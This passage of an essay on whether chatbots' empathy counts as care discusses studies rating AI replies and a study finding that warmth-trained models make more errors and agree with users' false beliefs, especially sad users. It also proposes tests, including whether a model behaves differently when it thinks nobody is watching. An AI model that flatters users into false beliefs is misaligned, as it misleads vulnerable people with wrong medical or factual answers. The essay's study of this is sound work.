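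Yet they rated the AI replies higher. The difference was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, where undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. It fell to about 0.2 in the third, which used the better human replies that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to depend on who wrote the human replies.

Participants also thought more effort had gone into the AI replies, and the more effort they saw in a reply, the more heard they felt. Judging a person's reply this way is sensible because a long, careful message takes up the writer's time, but it is misleading with a model, which has no free time to give up.

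### What a rating of one reply leaves out

Wenger and colleagues conclude that people benefit from AI empathy when they experience it, but they measured only how people felt just after reading a reply. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that other research is mixed, and that in some studies people found social behavior from AI unfulfilling or inappropriate.

A single reply also can't show whether the writer would remember the father's funeral a week later. It leaves out tone of voice and touch, which matter a lot to someone in a hospital bed. And it is a poor test of Halpern's worry about unspoken needs, because each account in these experiments described what had happened and invited sympathy.

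Most raters also can't tell whether the advice in a reply is right. A frightened patient may find a message comforting because it tells him that his chest pain is nothing to worry about. Caring conduct would at least include telling him to call an ambulance. Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, complain that researchers use the phrase "empathic AI" inconsistently and often don't make clear what the system does that is supposed to be empathic.

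### Training models to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer manner changes what a model tells people. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who is wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style. Their instructions asked for messages "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend." GPT-4o had to validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and say "we," but leave every fact unchanged. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the full instructions. The researchers then trained GPT-4o and four open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families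 on the rewritten replies.

To check that the training had worked, the researchers calculated how much more likely the new replies were to follow words like "my friend said" than "the stranger said." Human raters also found the new replies warmer. They then gave the original and warm models questions with clear right answers, 500 from each of three collections and 125 from a fourth.

| Question set | What it tests | Rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
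|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| MASK Disinformation | Resistance to conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average across all models and tasks. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worse combinations of model and question.

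The researchers then added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user said he was sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points.

They also had users state a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London. This increased errors in the original models too, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher. When the message included both a false belief and an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject the myth, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response" and went on to discuss it.

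The warm models were least accurate with sad users, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that raters are most impressed by AI replies to bad experiences. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that AI replies may be both best liked and least reliable when the user is in distress.

### Whether warmth itself caused the errors

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters rather than 877, but controlling for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

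The best check was to train three of the models on the same conversations in a direct, emotionally neutral "cold" style. Depending on the condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. Telling a model to be warm, without further training, also tended to make it less accurate, although the effect was smaller and less consistent.

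This is fairly strong evidence that something in the warm style caused the errors, but "warm" includes several behaviors here. A model trained on thousands of replies that validate people's feelings may learn to validate their opinions too. A close friend can be warm and still tell you that your cough needs an X-ray. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but they don't know whether this would keep models both warm and honest.

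The experiments also don't show how large the problem is in products that people use. The models date from 2024, and large companies may use more elaborate training to balance warmth and accuracy. People may rarely express grief while asking a factual question. But many companion apps probably rely on simple methods like those in the experiments. The risk also isn't confined to experiments, since OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because it had made the model too sycophantic.

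Ibrahim and colleagues could change a model's manner and see what happened to its conduct. Nobody could run this experiment on nurses, so surveys of nurses leave open whether faking warmth harms their care. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't examine whether the models' internal states had changed too, but Claude's reply about the prophetic paintings, given while its "loving" pattern was strengthened, suggests that internal warmth wouldn't guarantee better conduct either.

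The finding is a reason not to treat a chatbot's warmth as a sign of care, but it doesn't settle whether a model can be both warm and careful.

### Testing a chatbot's commitment

Researchers could test chatbots in most of the ways that would tell a committed nurse like Marie from a compliant one like Joyce, although some of these tests are much easier to adapt than others.

| Test | A version for a chatbot | Main difficulty |
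|---|---|---|
| An unforeseen need | A man asks how to cut a tablet in half and mentions that his wife takes the other half because they can afford only one prescription | Its training may have covered something similar |
| An unwelcome truth | A grieving woman is sure that a useless remedy is helping her | The model may have nothing to gain by lying |
| Consistency over long use | The same user comes back every night for a year | The company may replace the model during the year |
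| Its own mistake | The model discovers that it gave the user a wrong dose last week | It may have no record of last week |
| Nobody watching | The model has reason to think that nobody will read the conversation | It may recognize a test |
| No reward | The model will gain nothing by helping | It isn't clear what counts as a reward after training |
| A cost to helping | The model has to give something up for the user | It isn't clear that it has anything to lose |

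Willingness to tell an unwelcome truth is the easiest to test, and the questions with false beliefs were a simple version of that test. The warm models failed more often than the originals. But passing can be very weak evidence of devotion, since the cold models did better than the warm ones and hardly anyone would call them more devoted to their users. When a nurse tells a patient something he doesn't want to hear, it counts in her favor because she would probably rather he liked her, whereas a cold model may have no wish to be liked.

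Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who rate replies during training may reward warmth over correctness. A model that has learned to please people this way but still tells the grieving woman that her remedy doesn't work has passed a harder test than a model that never learned to please. Its timing and tact would matter too, as they would for a nurse.

The case of the man with the tablet tests whether a model detects a need that the user hasn't mentioned. A reply that only explains how to cut the tablet misses the problem behind his question. Researchers could write hundreds of cases like this and compare models, but a model's training text describes most of the troubles people have, so it is hard to know whether a need is new to the model. The developer may also have trained it to look for hints of hardship.

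If a model without feelings reliably noticed such things, that might be stronger evidence against Halpern's view than any emotionally numb nurse, who may be relying on old habits of worry. Halpern could reply that the model depends on such habits too, since it learned from people who worried and wrote about it.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues mention that AI can keep giving support without getting worse at it, which looks like a strength. But when a nurse is kind every night for a year, we are impressed because she must often have been tired, whereas a model doesn't tire. A model's answer to the same question can still change when the user sounds sad, as the warmth study showed. The company can also change the model overnight, and the user's companion of many months may then behave quite differently.

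Zhao cites earlier surveys in which she and her colleagues found that people who used Character.AI companions more tended to have lower well-being, although some said the companions gave them emotional support and made them less lonely. The surveys can't show which came first, because unhappy people may turn to companions more. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same users for months. They would also need to check whether companions ever encourage lonely users to call family.

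A test without observers is harder to arrange for a model. The nurse at four in the morning may believe she is alone, but a model has little reason to think that nobody will read its conversation. It may also recognize an artificial question, such as one from a user who says they feel down about everything and then asks whether the Earth is flat. A model that recognized the test would presumably try to answer correctly, so this problem makes passes less trustworthy but doesn't easily explain the warm models' errors. Researchers could instead study conversations with real users who consent.

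Reward is confusing for a different reason. A hospital can stop an audit and see which nurses keep doing what it checked. Developers reward a model during training, and after release it usually behaves the same way without further rewards. Every ordinary conversation is therefore, in a sense, a test without a reward, but passing it may only show that the training lasted.

The hardest test to adapt is whether the helper will give something up in order to help. Stopping to help someone doesn't make a chatbot miss a bus or get home late. Researchers could make it give up points in a game, but that is a sacrifice only if it wants points. They could also let it choose between helping a user and an activity it has said it prefers. That would be a better test if its stated preferences are real, which is part of what we want to find out.

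If a companion app tells a lonely user to log off and see his friends, the company that runs it may lose a paying customer. Whether the app does this is therefore some evidence of the company's commitment to its users, and the people who make up the company can certainly have commitments.

### Is conduct enough?

If a chatbot passed every test anyone could devise, some people would say we had the same grounds for calling it caring as we have for Marie. Meacham and Studley say much the same about robots. A ward manager judges Marie by her references, what relatives say and how she behaves on the ward. If this is enough for a nurse, it seems arbitrary to demand more from a machine.

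On a related view, which Wenger and colleagues describe, the question is whether the recipient feels comforted and cared for, regardless of whether the AI's empathy is real. Ovsyannikova and colleagues similarly point out that empathy is an interaction between two parties as well as one party's experience. This view is weaker than the first, because people can feel cared for while receiving bad care. Some of the warm models that gave people wrong answers probably made them feel cared for, as Larson's obstetrician did with his cigarette.

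People on the other side hold that conduct is evidence about a person only because we already know what people are like. A visitor who sees Marie miss her bus knows from his own life what usually makes someone do that. Because she has a body like his, grew up among other people and has been frightened herself, her conduct probably has the same kind of cause as his would. Philosophers call this the argument from analogy.

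Caring words are weaker evidence of care when they come from a language model than when they come from a person. The model learned to write from people who often did care about each other, so we would expect it to produce caring words whether or not it cares. Similarly, if a student has seen the answers before an exam, her perfect score is weak evidence that she understands the subject.

A defender of the chatbot can reply that we should set an exam with new questions, because a student who does well on those has probably learned the subject, however she started. Unforeseen needs are a useful test of the chatbot for the same reason. But success would mainly show that the model understands people, and Joyce could understand a frightened man perfectly well and still leave on time.

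More fundamentally, the tests were meant for choosing between motives. Marie and Joyce both want things, and selfish explanations of Marie's conduct become less convincing as the cases accumulate. The rival explanation for a chatbot's conduct is that its developers trained it to act this way. That explanation fits every case, so more cases do little to weaken it.

But being trained to help is compatible with being committed to helping. Nurses are also shaped by their training and their parents. If Marie's mother taught her to be kind, that explains how Marie came to be committed to her patients, and nobody would take it as proof that she isn't. The two sides actually disagree about whether training can produce a model that wants anything, and more examples of good conduct may not settle that.

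In the experiments with labels, people valued the same words less when told that a machine wrote them. The label mattered most for replies about shared feeling and care, and hardly at all for replies that showed understanding. That makes sense if people treat "I feel for you" as a claim about the speaker, which they doubt when the speaker is a program. General distrust probably plays a part too, because the label also made medical advice seem less reliable.

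In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, some people could choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a person. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that many chose to wait. Some waited just to have a person read what they had written, even though they would get no reply. A reader who doesn't reply does almost nothing for them, so good conduct can't have been all they wanted, and they may also have wanted somebody to know what they had written.
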